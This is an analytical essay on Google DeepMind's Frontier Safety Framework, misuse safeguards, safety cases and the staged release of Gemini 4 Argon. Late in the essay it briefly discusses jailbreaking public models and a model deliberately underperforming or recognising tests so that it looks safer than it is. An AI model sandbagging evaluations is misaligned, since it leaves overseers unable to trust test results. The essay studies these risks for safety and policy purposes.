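Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. The gap in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A more recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measures a model's lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached the same score. By this measure, on 3 December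 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The lag in cybersecurity seems somewhat longer. The UK institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

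None of these figures measures help with bioweapons. But if biology follows the same pattern, an open-weight model could cross the amateur threshold within about three to seven months of the first closed model. Blocking access to the closed model would then mainly delay misuse, unless the open-weight developer had managed to suppress the capability before release. Defenders could use those months to prepare, so societal readiness matters more than its place at the end of the paper's list suggests.

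Attackers may not even need an open-weight model if another company guards its closed model badly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that all frontier developers need to adopt the necessary safeguards, since an adversary can otherwise switch to a less secure system. Adoption is very uneven so far. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking the safeguards of frontier models varied by more than a hundredfold, so terrorists whom one model refuses could look for a less secure one. Developers' ignorance of the methods is probably not the main cause, since Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes safeguards that members of this industry body already use or are researching, along with their known limits.

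The approach also assumes that threat modelling will identify each danger before it leads to severe harm. If nobody has thought of a route to harm, nobody will test for it, and the developer may make an inability safety case for a dangerous model. Better safeguards against the amateur with a bioweapon would not help with a threat that nobody has identified.

### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz thinks the paper's discussion of misuse is good but too optimistic, especially about access control, jailbreaks and capability suppression. He says trying to keep bad actors away from the model has little chance of working. Shah and colleagues propose combining identity checks with monitoring for unusual activity and penalties for people who try to evade the rules. They take the idea from banking, where customers split up large transactions to avoid reporting requirements until lawmakers made that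 a crime.

The banking comparison is inconclusive, since criminals still launder money, but access restrictions can be useful without stopping every attacker. In the illustration above, limiting an attacker to five accounts cuts his chance of success from 63% to 5%. Mowshowitz's objection therefore applies more strongly to organised groups that can obtain many false identities than to a lone amateur.

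Mowshowitz's objection to the safety cases is more fundamental. For now, he would accept only the argument that a model is unable to cause the harm, not the argument that its safeguards survived red teaming. Shah and colleagues accept both, but they concede that early safety cases will rely heavily on qualitative evidence, and that developers lack a good way to turn the results of attacks into a number that clearly supports release. Mowshowitz's caution is therefore reasonable where the possible harm is a pandemic. However, his rule would prevent a developer from releasing a model above the threshold even to the public health researchers who would benefit most from it.

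Mowshowitz also worries that testers will underestimate a model because they haven't given it the right tools. The paper's answer is thorough elicitation, but there is no agreed point at which to stop. He also expects inability arguments to stop holding as models improve, and the paper largely agrees. It said in April 2025 that early evidence suggested existing models did not meaningfully help bad actors cause severe harm, and its other safeguards are designed for when that changes. It says the matching inability argument for misalignment "may stop applying soon". If the paper is right about that and Mowshowitz is right to accept no other argument for safety, developers will eventually have to stop releasing frontier models until someone can show how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

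## How Google applies the argument to Gemini

Google DeepMind applies this strategy through Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's published rules for testing its strongest models and deciding on safeguards and release. The current version, 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026. A footnote to its list of safeguards cites the 2025 paper's section on misuse.

Shah and colleagues cite an older version, 2.0, from February 2025. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier of thresholds and raised the recommended security for models that could enable severe misuse.

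### Three levels for misuse

In the framework, Google calls a capability threshold a Critical Capability Level. To set one, Google traces the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need. Version 3.1 has three such levels for misuse, and Google recommends the same degree of security for each.

| Critical Capability Level | What a model at this level can do | Google's reason for not recommending stricter security |
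|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft |
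| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The harm would develop more slowly, and society has other defences |

"Uplift" means the extra ability a model gives someone. Google measures it against a world without generative AI, so it compares an amateur who has Gemini with one who has a search engine, even if a rival's chatbot would help the amateur just as much. The spread of open-weight models therefore doesn't affect whether Gemini has reached a capability level, though it can affect whether Google releases the model, because Google considers other companies' models at a later stage.

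The lower tier consists of Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is "significant but not severe". Only one of them concerns misuse. It covers the same low- to medium-resourced people and the same weapons as the first row of the table, but less harm. Google doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. A chemical attack on one building is presumably significant and an engineered epidemic severe, but many possible attacks fall between the two. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no lower tier yet, so a model that made mid-sized ransomware attacks much easier might not reach any level.

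The recommended security, Security Level 2+, takes the second level of the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These measures include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, simulated attacks and round-the-clock incident response.

Google's reasoning about weapons is incomplete, because the thief and the attacker may be different people. A skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or post them online for any amateur to download. Google accepts that a leak "could be highly damaging", but Security Level 2+ is not designed to stop a determined government. Google recommends stricter security only for models that speed up AI research, a capability Shah and colleagues count among the dual-use dangers. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated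 AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities.

### From the alarm to the release decision

Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. Testers run dangerous capability evaluations, which the framework calls early warning evaluations, and give the model suitable tools and computing power. They reassess a later version in full only if it has gained abilities that could undermine the earlier case for release.

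Each Critical Capability Level has an alert threshold slightly below it, which provides the safety buffer that Shah and colleagues recommend. When a model crosses the threshold, Google examines how close it is to the level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the level, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means that Google decides whether its own alerts were false.

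Google applies the inability safety case as a rule: if the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable. If the model has reached a misuse level, Google builds safeguards, attacks them and estimates the remaining risk. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, Google must also write a safety case. Google can't release the model to outside users until an internal governance body decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can skip the full assessment for small releases to trusted testers if the same body considers them low-risk.

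For that decision, Google considers the strength of the safeguards, the size of the release, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other public models offer. It reasons that releasing Gemini adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

This argument is good for a single release but works badly as a policy for a whole industry. If every developer followed it, the least careful company would set the standard, and each new release would make the next one easier to justify. Google applies similar reasoning to model theft, and may accept weaker security than it recommends if comparable models are no better protected. It does warn that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

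Fraud and ordinary hacking are common enough for developers to learn from past cases, but engineered pandemics are not. A lack of recorded bioweapons misuse should therefore count very little in favour of weaker safeguards, although Google allows it to count.

For the misuse levels, Google requires deployment mitigations only when it releases a model to outsiders. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. Those controls might stop a rogue engineer, but they offer little protection against the senior executives Forethought worries about, because executives could presumably change them.

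### Gemini's results before Argon

When the paper came out in April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought existing models did not meaningfully help bad actors cause severe harm. Outsiders had little evidence to check this for Google's newest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had launched it in late March without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's limitations and safety results. Critics complained that this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

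Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, left the details to a technical report that would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. By August, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) referred readers to that report. Outsiders can use details published after a release to judge the company's record, but not to question the release beforehand.

The first warning came from cybersecurity. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), published in November by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes a model's results on tests for two of Google's cyber levels, one for autonomy (attacks the model carries out by itself) and one for uplift (helping people attack). The autonomy tests were capture-the-flag exercises of undergraduate to professional difficulty, in which the model has to break into a practice system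 and find a hidden piece of text. The uplift tests were eight challenges covering reconnaissance, making and using tools, and avoiding detection. The model reached neither level, but it crossed the alert threshold for uplift.

That November, Google published a separate framework report, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, alongside the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Google promised more essential information in this model card than in earlier ones. The report's cyber threat modelling starts from real high-impact attacks. Experts estimated what each step had cost the attackers, and Google assessed how far foreseeable AI could reduce those costs.

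Estimating the cost of each step separately matters because AI may speed up only some of them. If nine steps of an attack cost $1,000 each and the tenth costs $91,000, a model that makes the first nine free cuts the total by 9%, while one that halves the cost of the tenth cuts it by 45.5%. A high average score on hacking exercises could therefore overstate the danger, and one new skill could matter more than the average suggests.

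Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also passed the cyber alert threshold without reaching the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archive's summary of Google's card. At this stage Google could still argue that its models were unable to cause severe harm through cyberattacks. But passing the alert threshold is a sign that this argument may soon fail, so the April 2025 judgement was already less secure for cyberattacks than "unreached" suggests.

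### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". Before releasing it to the public, Google gave it to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and offered the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The stated aim was to keep hackers from misusing it. Google also said that it had designed Argon to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

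Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the vetted experts got Argon without its guardrails through the Fairwind Program. This is close to the access restrictions that Shah and colleagues proposed. Defenders need the full version because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Google said that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world.

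The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post (2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out the company's approach to safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

Thirteen days is a short head start for defenders. A hospital may need longer to install a single software update, and open-weight models take months to catch up with closed ones. So the value of the scheme depends mostly on what continued after 13 October. Defenders retain an advantage if vetted defenders keep the unguarded version while the public one reliably refuses to help attackers, but most of that advantage disappears if attackers can jailbreak the public version.

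In its October model card, Google reportedly could not rule out that Argon had reached the biological and cyber levels. An inconclusive test can't show that a model lacks a capability, so the inability safety case would fail in both areas, even if nobody had shown that Argon could help an amateur build a weapon.

Google's framework is unclear about what to do when a misuse assessment is inconclusive. It has one rule for models whose assessment indicates that they have reached a level and another for models whose assessment indicates that they haven't, but no separate rule for this case. The cautious solution is to treat the model as if it had reached the level, since the alternative would reward a developer for running weak tests. Argon would then need a mitigation-based safety case, and its public release would depend on evidence that its safeguards work.

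Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on that evidence. Google evaluated the safeguards' coverage of cybersecurity and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then assessed how well they withstand jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm. The safeguards include training, checks while the model is running, monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts. The report includes a capability assessment for harmful manipulation but no matching section on safeguards, which suggests that Google still relied on the model's inability there.

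The weapons assessment also covers evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested) and deliberate underperformance. Both bear on the second premise of the misuse argument, because a model that deliberately underperforms could make an inability case look sound when it isn't. Preventing misuse here depends on addressing misalignment, since a developer can't decide which users to keep out if its model's test results understate what those users could do with it.

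If Google could no longer show inability, Mowshowitz's rule would have blocked the public release, but Google's procedure allows it. Their disagreement about safety cases therefore has practical consequences for Argon, and the quality of the jailbreak tests matters much more than it did for earlier Gemini models.

### Who decides, and at what cost

A member of GovAI's team, writing in a personal capacity, reviewed the framework in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). The reviewer considers the new edition a real improvement, mainly because of its earlier thresholds and stronger security. The reviewer's main complaints are that Google relies on its own judgement and that outsiders have few ways to hold it to account.

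The new section on governance is a single short paragraph in which Google says it has assigned responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns. The reviewer points out that Google doesn't say who makes which decision, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google also doesn't specify when it will bring in outside experts or what it will show them. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

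Google's practice with Argon was better than its written rules on this last point. Its safety report includes independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, and the US government had early access. But Google described that access as voluntary, and the framework would let it do less next time. The governance complaint still applies, because the framework doesn't identify who at Google decided that 13 days of restricted access were enough, or what findings would have led to a longer delay.

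A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues instead that the main constraint is whether Google's leadership will make sacrifices, and that better plans from the safety team won't help much if it won't. The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro supports this view, since publishing a safety document on time is one of the easiest things a developer can do. Argon is evidence against it, because Google withheld its most powerful model from most paying customers and by October 2026 was publishing a safety report of more than 90 pages.

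But the delay was short, and Google had other reasons for it. Anthropic had already restricted its most advanced model in a similar way. A company might also have done this only to protect its standing with Washington. In June the US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two public models, and Google's chief executive had signed a voluntary accord on AI risks at the White House the day before Google announced Argon.

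A harder test would come if a model's safeguards kept failing while competitors sold equally capable models. Holding the model back could cost Google months of revenue, and its rules would allow executives to cite those competitors as a reason to release it. Both criticisms apply in this case. Leaders who are willing to give up revenue for safety can manage with vague rules, so precise rules and a named person with the power to stop a release matter most when leaders are unwilling to do so.
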